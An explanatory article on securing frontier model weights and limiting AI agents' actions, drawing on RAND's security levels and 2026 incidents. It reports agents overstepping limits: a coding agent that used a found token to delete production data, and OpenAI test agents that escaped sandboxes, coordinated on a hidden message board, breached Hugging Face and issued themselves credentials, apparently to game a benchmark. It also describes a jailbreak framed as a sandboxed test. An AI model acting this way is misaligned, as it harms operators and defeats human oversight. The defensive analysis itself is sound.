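# Access controls for frontier model weights and high-impact AI agent actions

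## What access control means for model weights and AI agents

Access control is the part of computer security that determines which people and programs may use a resource and what they may do with it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable AI systems, apply it to model weights and to the actions of AI agents. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Agents are programs in which a language model chooses steps and carries them out through software tools, for example by editing code, querying a database or sending email. Most of the vocabulary of access control is older than both, and Saltzer and Schroeder set out much of it in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* in 1975.

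### The basic terms

A frontier model's weights are stored in files that take up terabytes, according to RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimated that running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the fragments of words that a language model processes). A thief who copies the weights avoids nearly all of the training cost. The thief also avoids the developer's usage limits and monitoring, which work only while the model stays on machines that the developer controls.

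A caller is any person or program that asks a system for access or for an action, and an automated caller is a program that does so. Each caller acts on the authority of a principal, which is a person or organisation. Saltzer and Schroeder used "principal" more broadly, for any entity that receives authorizations, but they also called it "the unit of accountability". The term matters because somebody must be accountable for what a program does, such as deleting the wrong file.

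A caller presents a credential, such as a key, a token or a certificate, which the system uses to establish who the caller is. This is authentication. Deciding what the caller may do is a separate step, called authorization. A system can identify a caller correctly and still let them do far too much.

Access limits usually follow the rule of least privilege. The *least privilege* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, restricts "users (or processes acting on behalf of users)" to the minimum access their assigned tasks require. That minimum includes how long access lasts. A caller with standing access always has permission, while a caller with just-in-time access gets permission for one task and then loses it. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* describes AccessManager, an internal service that grants just-in-time access. Requests to reach the storage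 that holds model weights need approval from more than one party, and the resulting grants expire. An audit log records who asked for what and what the system allowed. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists detailed logging among its protections for unreleased weights, along with encryption, multi-factor authentication and multi-party approval.

### Four callers in one laboratory

In a laboratory that has trained a model and keeps the weights private, a researcher studies how the model works internally. An inference server loads the model and responds to customers' requests. A training job runs for weeks, adjusting the weights of the next version and saving a snapshot, or checkpoint, at intervals. A coding agent takes a task from an engineer, edits the laboratory's software and runs the tests.

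| Caller | Principal | What it asks for | What the task needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Herself, as a member of staff | The weight files | Experiments on the weights, run on the laboratory's machines for the length of a project |
| Inference server | The laboratory | The full weights of one model, at every start | Loading that model and sending text out, at all hours |
| Training job | The team that launched it | Reading and writing weights | Its own checkpoints and training data, until the run ends |
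| Coding agent | The engineer who set the task | Whatever its current plan calls for | One code repository and a test database |

Least privilege means closing the gap between the last two columns. The researcher asks for a file when she needs the result of an experiment. RAND found that most uses of weights, like hers, do not require flexible read access to all of them. The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to restrict access. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

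The inference server needs the whole model around the clock, so standing access is hard to avoid. The difficulty is preventing the server from releasing the weights it holds. Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary calls this confinement, which means giving a borrowed program access to data while "ensuring that the program cannot release the information".

The coding agent needs no weights at all, even though a model drives it. It sends text to an inference server and gets text back. What makes it awkward is that nobody can list its permissions fully in advance, because it picks its steps as it goes. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey of the field, put the requirement in symbols. Take all the plans that would reach the goal well enough. Write A(π) for the permissions that a plan π requires, and G for the permissions that the agent currently holds. The agent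 should look for a plan with

A(π) ⊆ G,

that is, one that needs nothing outside its present grant, and should ask for more only if it finds none. Suppose the task is to fix a failing test. The agent could reproduce the fault with invented data, or it could copy customer records out of the live database. Every permission in the copying plan may be indispensable to that plan, and an engineer who trims permissions to fit it will find nothing to trim. The task never required it. For an agent, then, least privilege has to start with the choice of plan.

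### Guarding a secret and permitting an act

A request to read weights and a request to delete a database pass through the same stages. The caller presents a credential, and the system authenticates it, checks a policy, allows or denies the request, and logs it. The same tools can therefore control both kinds of request, but the consequences of a mistake differ.

If an outsider uses the researcher's stolen credential to copy the weights, the laboratory cannot undo the theft. It can revoke the credential to stop further reads, but as Zhou and Zhang observe, revocation cannot recall information that a recipient already has. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked", citing press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. A control on weights therefore has to prevent even one unauthorized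 copy for as long as the model is worth stealing. A detailed audit log of the copying will help investigators but will not make the weights secret again.

An agent's actions come one at a time, so the laboratory has more chances to control them. It can judge each one separately, letting the coding agent edit files freely but holding any deletion until a person has reviewed it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this a prescript, a rule meant to make room for human judgment. The laboratory can also cap actions, with a budget or a maximum number of messages an hour, and design them to be reversible.

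The two cases overlap because some agent actions, such as mailing a customer list to a stranger, cannot be undone. Checking each action separately can also miss their combined effect. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two other agents, each with its own limit of one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. An agent's actions are therefore not all correctable just because its requests arrive separately. A request deserves more prevention when less of its effect could be reversed the next day.

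### Refusals, filters and sandboxes

Several other safeguards pass for access control in ordinary talk. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) draws the main distinction. Alignment work makes harmful or unauthorized actions less likely, while security measures limit what a system can reach or affect. (Monitoring, the remaining safeguard on OpenAI's list, detects trouble so that people can respond.)

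Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is an alignment measure. The model will probably refuse, but the probability depends on the wording, the context and whether anyone has altered the weights. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes how staff at Mindgard, a security company, got past the refusals of Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 and obtained bomb-making instructions. They interfered with the model's standing instructions and presented the session as a sandboxed test. A permission check does not depend on phrasing. If the coding agent's credential does not cover the weight store, the agent cannot gain access by rewording its request. Permission checks fail for other reasons, such as software flaws, stolen credentials and carelessly granted permissions.

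Input and output filters inspect the content of a request or reply, but they generally cannot determine whether the person asking is entitled to ask. After OpenAI agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face tried to investigate using leading closed models. According to CBS News, those models' safety guardrails misclassified the reverse engineering as an attempted exploit and blocked it, so the company turned to models it could run itself. An attacker and the victim's investigators can send much the same text, but a rule based on who is asking could have distinguished them.

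A sandbox, the control most similar to authorization, is an enclosed environment that limits what a program inside it can touch, and it often enforces an access policy. Its limits apply to whatever runs inside it, whereas authorization depends on who is making a request and what they are requesting. If a sandbox has a network route to an outside service and contains a working credential for it, the program inside can do anything on that service that the credential allows. Authorization also depends on sandboxing, because a narrow credential is little help when the agent can search the disk and find a broader one. OpenAI's account accordingly lists sandboxes, network isolation and the reduction of standing privileges as separate pieces of work.

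### An agent told not to delete a database

Suppose the coding agent has a written instruction never to delete a database, and also holds a credential that allows deletion. Zhou and Zhang supply a test for this situation. Let P be the policy that the user approved. Let E be the set of effects that the credentials and checks in force would actually let through. Leaving aside the translation between the policy's vocabulary and the software's, the requirement is

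E ⊆ effects that P permits.

Deletion is in E but not in P, so the requirement fails when the engineer issues the credential, even if the agent never deletes anything. An evaluation that checks only behaviour would pass this agent, which is why Zhou and Zhang want tests to also cover the unauthorized effects that remain possible.

Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out a coding agent from the software company Replit when, by his account, it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies (Fortune, 2025). He said this happened during a declared "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems, but the agent was still able to make changes.

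The better-documented case dates from April 2026. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane gives the customer's account. He founded PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's test environment when it hit a credential mismatch. It searched for a token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent used it to delete the live data volume with a single request to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

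Crane stresses that the agent had been given written safety rules and later "confessed" to breaking them, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The rule he reproduces is about destructive commands in git, a version-control program. It doesn't explicitly cover deleting a storage volume, although the same intent applies. The model generated the confession after the event, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. Crane's conclusion that system prompts are "advisory, not enforcing" still holds without this evidence.

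Railway's own account agrees on the essentials. The request carried a valid token, writes Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, so the system ran it as it would have run the same command from a person or a deployment script. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. The two sides disagree about whether the customer could have had a narrower token. Crane says that every Railway token carried full powers. Abdelwahab lists several narrower kinds, says that this token had the broadest scope available, and concedes that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. On either version authentication worked, and authorization did what the token's scope told it to do. The mistake came earlier, when a token for managing domains received power over the whole account and then sat on a disk as standing access. (Credentials made for agents, in place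 of ones borrowed from people, are one response.)

The deletion was also reversible, unlike a theft of weights. PocketOS at first relied on a three-month-old backup, but Railway then recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Until then, Railway's API had deleted volumes immediately, while its web dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the 48-hour window for both. The delay protects data whatever led the agent to request the deletion, even if it ignored an instruction, as long as someone notices within that time.

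### When the developer publishes the weights

Many developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer control who has access to them. RAND excluded these models from its study, reasoning that securing particular copies of a public model has no value.

The developer's other safeguards weaken at the same moment. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* reports on a joint paper in which Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that whoever holds the weights can change or remove a model's safety behaviour, and that safeguards run by the provider "are no longer universally enforceable". People do remove this behaviour, and CBS News found more than 8,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for "abliterated", which describes a model altered to stop refusing requests.

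Whether developers should publish model weights is a separate question. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, partly because defenders need capable models too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, disputed their claim that openness makes safeguards easier to develop. Neither side suggests that a developer can control copies of a model after publishing it.

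Actions can still be controlled after a model's weights are published. A company that runs a downloaded model can still verify its cryptographic signature, as Microsoft and NVIDIA advise, to confirm that the file is the one the developer released. An agent built on that model still needs a credential to delete someone else's database, even if all of the model's refusals have been removed.

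## Whom the controls are meant to stop

How strict access controls need to be depends on who is trying to get past them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), RAND's study of weight theft, divides attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC), from OC1 to OC5. Operational capacity covers an attacker's money, expertise, staff, infrastructure and existing access. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. RAND also defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attacker that a system at each level can probably stop.

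| Class | Who it includes | Matching level | Some of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers who attack at random | SL1 | Least privilege, multi-factor authentication, a log of access |
| OC2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted efforts | SL2 | Weights stored only on servers, physical security keys for sensitive steps |
| OC3 | Criminal syndicates, well-funded terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Interfaces that hinder copying, multi-party approval, a programme against insider threats |
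| OC4 | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies in their standard operations | SL4 | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, vetting of investors |
| OC5 | The most capable states, in their few top-priority operations | SL5 | A completely isolated network for stored weights, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5, because stronger attackers are more likely to break any one layer. In 2024 RAND judged that no organisation could yet reach SL5. It offered the levels as benchmarks rather than as a standard, and did not prescribe a level for any particular model.

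### How RAND made its estimates

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, eight of them in security. The others were government security specialists, security experts from industry, independent AI experts and two specialists in insider threats. The researchers used the interviews and published cases to list 38 ways an attacker might get closer to the weights, such as guessing a password or bribing an employee.

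The experts then scored how feasible each route was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score reflects the chance that a single operation succeeds. The experts assumed that the attacker is the best in the class at that kind of attack and that the target is an average technology company with SL1 protection. An operation succeeds if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remain.

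The published scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion and are not a calculated mean. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the routes, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers showed the experts tentative scores, collected objections, held workshops and discarded claims that documented attacks contradicted.

This is enough to put attacks in a rough order and to decide where a defence belongs. RAND generally placed a defence at the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 on the route it blocks. The scores cannot give the probability that a particular laboratory will lose its weights. They describe a weaker victim than a well-defended laboratory, and they cover one operation at a time. If a single operation had a 5 percent chance of success, to take an invented figure, the chance that at least one of twenty independent attempts succeeded would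 be

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

The estimates are also less certain for stronger attackers. Experts largely agreed about OC1 to OC3 and about ordinary digital attacks. They disagreed about spies, break-ins and compromised suppliers, and about what would stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The count of attack routes open only to stronger attackers also varies within the study. One chapter lists eight that are probably infeasible below OC4, while Nevo and colleagues write in their summary that "about a dozen" are probably infeasible for nonstate actors.

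The scores describe 2024, and attackers have since gained better tools. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people without special expertise. An earlier RAND study had found no statistically significant benefit from AI assistance. If amateurs can now do what once took a professional, a system built to SL1 or SL2 will stop fewer people than that level is meant to stop.

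### Which attacks access control can stop

RAND grouped the 38 routes into nine categories. Access control bears on them very unevenly.

| Category | Routes | What access control contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen or guessed credentials | 4 | Limits what each credential opens, and for how long |
| Ways around the main security system | 3 | Brings forgotten copies and neglected logins under the same rules |
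| Human intelligence: bribery, extortion, planted staff, pressure on the organisation | 5 | Limits what one recruited person can do alone |
| Supply chain | 3 | Limits what suppliers can reach, but does not remove flaws in their products |
| Unauthorized code | 4 | Limits the damage after entry, but does not prevent entry |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Caps queries to the model, but does not repair flaws in AI software |
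| Attacks on the access control system itself | 4 | Little, because the attacker has broken the control |
| Eavesdropping, leaked signals, entry to isolated networks | 3 | Little |
| Physical access | 7 | Little without guards, locks and tamper-resistant hardware |

The top three rows contain 12 of the 38 routes, but their share of the risk could be higher or lower than a third because attackers use some routes far more often than others. For example, RAND cites a Google Cloud finding that weak passwords accounted for nearly half of security incidents on customers' accounts.

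Access controls can protect forgotten copies of the weights only if somebody looks for those copies. A researcher may leave a temporary copy on a less secure machine, or a training job may leave old checkpoints behind. A thief can then take one of these copies and bypass the rules on the main weight store. RAND therefore recommends moving all copies onto a small number of monitored systems, which many other controls also require.

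Unknown software flaws are harder to defend against. They are called zero-days because the software's maker has had no days to fix them. An attacker who exploits one may get in without presenting a credential. Least privilege still helps, because the program the attacker takes over may have little access of its own. But an attacker with dozens of zero-days can break through several layers of defense in turn, and RAND expects capable states to have that many.

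An attacker who imitates a model through its public interface may be a paying customer with a valid credential. The attacker can train a new model on the old one's answers, which is called distillation, or try to work out the weights from those answers, which is called extraction. RAND's experts rated extraction anywhere from very easy to obviously infeasible. Researchers have used ordinary access to recover one component of several OpenAI models, the embedding matrices. Each query is legitimate on its own, so defenders have to look at a caller's total use, which is harder when one attacker spreads the queries over many accounts.

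### Outsiders posing as staff

An outsider with an employee's credential looks like that employee to a computer system. Such credentials can be cheap to get. RAND cites a phishing service that cost $400 a month, tricked people into giving up their logins, and could defeat common forms of multi-factor authentication. Physical security keys resist phishing better, so the SL2 benchmark includes them.

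Better authentication does not help if the attacker controls the employee's computer. The attackers who breached the password manager LastPass first got into an employee's home computer through a flaw in a media program, which the program's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. They recorded the employee's password as it was typed and used it to reach sensitive company material. By then, only limits on what the employee was authorized to access could reduce the damage.

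The most dangerous credentials often belong to people who rarely use them. Experts told RAND that even well-layered systems may give certain operations or legal staff "break glass" access for emergencies, sometimes including all the relevant encryption keys. Anyone who steals such a credential bypasses most of the other defences. Suppliers' credentials create a similar risk. The attackers who took background-check data on tens of millions of people from the US Office of Personnel Management used a credential stolen from a subcontractor.

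### Insiders

Insiders do not need to steal a credential. RAND called them one of the biggest risks for a system at SL2 but left them out of that level's threat model. It put disgruntled employees in OC3, alongside criminal syndicates. The experts broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. Which insiders a developer should have to defend against is less settled, as the dispute over Anthropic's security standard shows.

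RAND points out that a spy recruiting an employee can lie about both identity and purpose. An employee who thinks AI is advancing too fast may meet someone who claims to be slowing it down, and one who wants more openness may meet someone posing as a transparency campaigner. Loyalty offers limited protection, because the employee may not believe they are doing anything wrong. States can also train candidates and place them in jobs years before using them.

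The SL3 measures reduce the number of people who can reach the weights and require those people to use interfaces that hinder copying. They also work against outsiders posing as staff, since a stolen credential gives no more access than its owner had.

Many insiders cause harm by accident. In 2023 Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, including passwords, keys and more than 30,000 internal messages, through an access token that gave access to more than they intended. A narrower token could have prevented the exposure, whereas background checks could not.

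### The organisation's own leadership

Executives are harder to stop because they decide who gets access. RAND lists "organizationally approved access" as an attack route. In this route, some or all of an organisation's leaders knowingly cooperate with the attacker, perhaps for payment and often in secret. An outsider can also gain leverage over the whole organisation. For example, an investor might promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, without the company realising that the investor is working for someone else.

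An access control system can work correctly and still permit misuse, because someone with the authority to change the policy can make it allow an authorized caller's request. Multi-party approval adds protection only if the other approvers can refuse their superiors without losing their jobs. RAND's SL4 benchmark therefore calls for the security team to have the power to resist other parts of the organisation, and it extends vetting to investors and other people with influence. SL5 adds encryption keys that nobody can recover by an alternative path, which removes one way for an administrator to make an exception.

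These measures address leaders who help a thief. RAND's study covers only theft, copying and imitation of weights, so it does not assess a leader who leaves the weights in place and secretly uses the model without its safeguards. It also does not fully account for governments. RAND warns that its analysis mostly assumes a foreign state acting covertly, and that a company will find the weights much harder to secure if intelligence services conduct such operations in their own country.

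### Agents that exceed their task

RAND's attacker classes are people and organisations. In July 2026, the intruders were AI agents that OpenAI was running. Hostile text can mislead an agent into exceeding its task, but OpenAI's account of this incident includes no outside attacker.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model and says GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran the agents in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet, and let them fetch software packages through an internal server running Artifactory, a JFrog product.

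Many research workloads shared one credential for that server. The agents needed it to fetch packages, but it also let them leave files for one another. From May they used it to build up an improvised message board, without exploiting any flaw. In late June agents exploited a flaw that gave the shared credential administrator rights. OpenAI took the server offline on July 5, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed its cyber tests on July 7. The next day agents reached the internet through a different, previously unknown flaw.

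On July 10 an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them for other agents to use. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. Sharing on this scale weakens any defence that relies on most agents behaving well, because all of them can use what one agent discovers.

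Between July 11 and July 13, the agents ran code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets at Hugging Face. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together). They obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Broad permissions made this easier. For example, one worker's service credential could read a secret belonging to the tool that manages access to Hugging Face's clusters.

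Narrower permissions stopped some attempts. A GPT-5.6 agent took one machine's temporary credential and could read information about that machine, but Hugging Face's systems denied its requests for wider listings and stored secrets. Agents also changed a private code repository and proposed merging the change, but the change never reached production. OpenAI reported no impact on its own customer data or products.

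OpenAI's research network fared worse. On July 19, agents running on another unreleased model found signing-key material from the earlier attack in a part of the package server that anyone on the network could read without logging in. They used it to issue themselves new administrator credentials, then gained control of a cluster and reached tokens for OpenAI's cloud secrets and identity services. Revoking an agent's credential achieves little if the agent can make another one that the system accepts.

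OpenAI had opportunities to stop this earlier. An alert on June 27 led responders to the message board, but on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop the test. This was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion only on July 20, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. Independent evidence about those earlier weeks is thin. OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

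Accounts of the agents' aim differ somewhat. OpenAI concluded that they were trying to cheat by finding the test's answers. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, 93 percent were among the 198, out of 898, that no model had ever solved. METR thought the attack was more about understanding the scoring than stealing answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). On any of these accounts, a control that detected only malicious intent could have missed the attack, but a limit on the shared credential would have applied regardless of the agents' aim.

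OpenAI argues that its commercial products are safer than the test setup. In preliminary experiments, the production software and instructions reduced the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during the test by more than a hundredfold. But OpenAI measured this reduction after the event, and even a low rate of attacks can produce an intrusion when many agents run for a long time and share what they find.

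As part of the cleanup, OpenAI had shut down the workloads using the research model's family and locked down the weights by July 23. Although the emergency involved the whole company, it took six more days to identify and shut down another checkpoint from the same family. OpenAI then moved the affected checkpoints into restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations.

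### The record of leaks and thefts

The public record of lost weights consists of two leaks, Meta's in March 2023 and Mistral's in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive confirmed the second. A leak differs from a theft by intrusion because someone who received the files legitimately can pass them on without breaking in. The International AI Safety Report, a review by an international group of experts, stated that no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025.

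The Hugging Face intrusion does not clearly change that record. OpenAI's summary of what the agents obtained there lists credentials, limited internal data and code repositories, but no model weights.

The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying leaves the original files in place, so a laboratory would not notice anything missing. RAND reports that most advanced, persistent attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

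## How weights can be used without being copied

Because a laboratory might never notice that its weights were stolen, it has to make copying them impractical in advance. Most uses of weights do not require reading the file, so the laboratory can forbid reading it directly and offer narrower services instead. It can also limit how fast data leaves the machines that hold the weights, so that a thief who gets past those services still needs a long time to copy the file.

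### Removing direct access

The first step is to find the existing copies. At SL2, RAND accepts that researchers may have made untracked copies, as long as the laboratory either blocks copies that break its rules or regularly searches its network for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few centrally managed places. There may be one copy for training, one for research and one for serving customers, but a researcher cannot make another for convenience. The machines that hold these copies do not run less secure software, and the laboratory does not share the machines with other organisations, although cloud customers commonly do. A complete register of copies would probably have shortened OpenAI's search for leftover checkpoints after the Hugging Face intrusion.

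The laboratory then withdraws permission to read the file. RAND applies this even to authorized users, except in an isolated room described below, because anyone who can read a file can easily copy it. The access rules determine which operations each caller may request on the file without opening it, whereas in an ordinary company they determine who may open a document.

Those operations go through an interface, software between the callers and the weights. RAND recommends that this software offer only simple forms of access and contain as little outside code as possible, because every extra feature gives an attacker something to try. For sufficiently capable models, the laboratory should leave no way to bypass the interface's limits or monitoring. Outside companies' services get no access to the weights, and staff must renew their permissions periodically.

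Some jobs, such as setting up a new data centre, need a full copy of the weights. In RAND's design, several people, including a senior executive, approve each such job for a number of copies fixed in advance. The same rules apply to new copies as to existing ones, and at most 20 people can make copies.

### Three kinds of interface

RAND describes three designs for SL3 and leaves the security team free to reject or add to them.

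| Design | What a caller may run | What may leave | Who may use it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reviewed functions | Only functions that the security team has certified | The results of those functions | The public for text, trusted researchers for training | A function that reveals more than the reviewers realised |
| B. Limited output | Any code | A small amount of data, for example under 1 percent of the weights' size a year | Up to 100 people | Several accounts pooling their allowances |
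| C. Isolated network | Any code, with unlimited output inside the room | What people remember or write on paper | Up to 50 people | A smuggled storage device |

Customers use design A. Text goes in, and tokens come out, sometimes with the scores from which the model chose them.

Fine-tuning, which adjusts a trained model using further examples, needs a wider interface. RAND proposes two functions. The forward function takes input vectors, runs them through the model layer by layer, and returns the final layer's results. The backward function takes gradients for the final layer, which show how a small change in each result would affect the error, and works back through the layers to return gradients for the inputs. The software can update the weights on the protected side, so the researcher directs the training without receiving the weights.

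Design B suits a researcher who cannot predict what she will want to run. RAND's example is a server with one entrance, where she uploads code and data, and one exit, which releases at most 400 KB an hour. At that rate, about 3.5 GB could leave in a year, equal to 0.35 percent of a 1 TB model. The limit is also about nine times the rate at which a person can read, which RAND estimates at 100 bits a second.

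RAND also suggests giving each approved researcher a quota of 1 GB a month and fixing the maximum number of accounts, for example at 50. One researcher using the full quota would need 83 years to steal a 1 TB model. Fifty researchers working together, or one attacker controlling all 50 accounts, would need 20 months. They could take 60 percent of the model in a year, far above RAND's example of a 1 percent total limit. A laboratory that sets individual quotas therefore also has to limit the total across all accounts.

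In design C, engineers work freely on machines with no network connections and disabled external ports, in a room where guards stop anyone from bringing storage devices in or out. RAND considers this promising for the most flexible work, although it costs more and is hard to extend to many people. Its safety depends on how little a person can take out of the room in memory or on paper, and RAND expects it to become harder to ensure that nobody is carrying digital technology.

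### How an interface can leak

An interface can leak the weights even if it bans code that copies them. RAND gives the example of a function that returns one weight by its position in the file. A single call reveals almost nothing, but a program can repeat the call until it has every weight.

RAND's other example looks more innocent. Researchers often need to run a model with a loss function, a formula that turns the model's errors into a single number. If they can choose any formula they like and see the number, RAND warns, an engineer can easily extract the weights. A toy model with one layer shows why. Let W be its table of weights, x the input and y the output, so that

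y = Wx.

If x has a 1 in position j and zeros everywhere else, y is column j of the table. If the caller also defines the loss as entry i of the output, the function returns

L = yᵢ = Wᵢⱼ,

which is one of the weights. Real models have many layers with other operations between them, so their weights are not so easy to read off. But the toy case shows that a function can give away a weight without containing any instruction to copy it.

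Reviewers therefore have to consider what a caller could learn from thousands of permitted calls as well as from one. RAND's SL3 monitoring adds up unusual behaviour across each user's sessions, and across all users at a given time, so that splitting calls among many accounts does not hide them.

### Two sets of controls from 2026

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) turned the SL3 benchmark into a framework of 262 controls, adapted from SP 800-53, a NIST catalogue of security measures. The controls address 31 attack routes that RAND rates as highly feasible. RAND designed them so that a laboratory could put them in place step by step within six to 12 months. No laboratory has yet had time to confirm that timeline, because RAND published the framework on 25 August 2026.

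The other set, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), is a preliminary draft for the highest level, written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical work involves security engineers from frontier laboratories. It adapts the same NIST catalogue but starts with requirements for things that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is meant for defending against an attacker who could spend up to $1 billion and have the equivalent of 1,000 experts work for years. The goal is for laboratories to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to.

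The design has two layers. The outer layer is a network for developing, training and running models, with no connection to any external network. The inner layer consists of weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the protected models and everything that needs direct access to them. Researchers can try out new code in the outer layer, but code enters an enclave only after it has been tested and cryptographically signed.

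The two levels ask for different things on access. The SL3 column below follows RAND's 2024 benchmark.

| | SL3 | SL5 Standard, version 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Where the weights are | A few centrally managed stores on dedicated machines | Weight enclaves, each inside a single facility |
| Code that can touch them | Reviewed functions, or any code behind an output limit or on an isolated network | Tested and signed code only, with no interactive coding |
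| Limit on outgoing data | Required only where design B allows arbitrary code | A hardware cap on everything leaving an enclave |
| Public customers | Text in, tokens out | No connection to the SL5 network |
| Moving the full weights | Approved copying to a registered location | Encrypted physical media, when the transfer exceeds the cap |

SL3 lets a company keep selling access to the model it protects. The SL5 draft is mainly for a laboratory close to automating its own AI research, where Thiergart and colleagues expect the model to be worth more for internal work than for sale. They plan for AI models to write and run experiments. The model's weights stay in an enclave, while the code it writes runs outside in confined environments with tighter restrictions.

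Even when code is signed, calls that each look harmless can together cause a leak. Thiergart and colleagues call these composition attacks and report that current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent them. They propose checking that operations run in an approved order, or verifying larger blocks of operations as a whole and allowing only those. Their draft leaves open whether either approach works for ordinary training and research.

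Training spread over several sites is also unsolved. Each enclave must stay within one facility, and enclaves may not connect to one another over a network. In standard distributed training, each group of machines calculates gradients, which are used to change every weight, and frequently exchanges them with the other groups. One exchange can be as large as the model, so a data transfer limit low enough to stop theft also stops the training. Thiergart and colleagues say that such training may prove infeasible or need very different methods. One speculative possibility is to carry the gradients between sites on physical media once a day. The rule against network connections might change if encrypted long-distance links could withstand a state attacker, but Thiergart and colleagues do not know whether that is possible, even with several encryption devices in a row.

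### Limits on outgoing data

An egress limit caps how much data may leave a protected environment in a given time. Unlike an interface, it does not require the defender to understand what a caller is doing. It takes advantage of the size of the weights, since a thief must move terabytes to steal a frontier model, compared with a few kilobytes to steal passwords.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict outbound traffic from the environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests theft. Anthropic expected the limits to eventually become so low that even an attacker who had otherwise compromised much of the company would find it very difficult to remove the weights before anyone noticed. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025),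 Anthropic lists the controls among its main security measures and concedes that the first version of its protections "will almost certainly not be perfect". Introducing the controls also required Anthropic to find out what data was leaving its systems and why, which improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks.

The SL5 draft emphasizes the bandwidth cap more than alarms. Its hardware limit must make theft too slow even if nobody detects the attempt. A skilled attacker can avoid setting off an alarm by imitating normal activity, but can't get data out faster than the hardware allows.

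The arithmetic is simple. If S is the size of the weights and R is the rate at which data can leave, the time needed is

T = S / R.

For an illustrative model with 2 TB of weights, and counting 4 bytes of outgoing text per token:

| Route out | Rate | Time to move 2 TB |
|---|---|---|
| Fast connection | 100 MB a second | 5.6 hours |
| Limited connection | 1 MB a second | About 23 days |
| One server producing 10,000 tokens a second | 40 KB a second | About 579 days |
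| A thousand such servers | 40 MB a second | About 14 hours |

The calculation assumes that the thief can use all the outgoing capacity, so it gives the defender's worst case.

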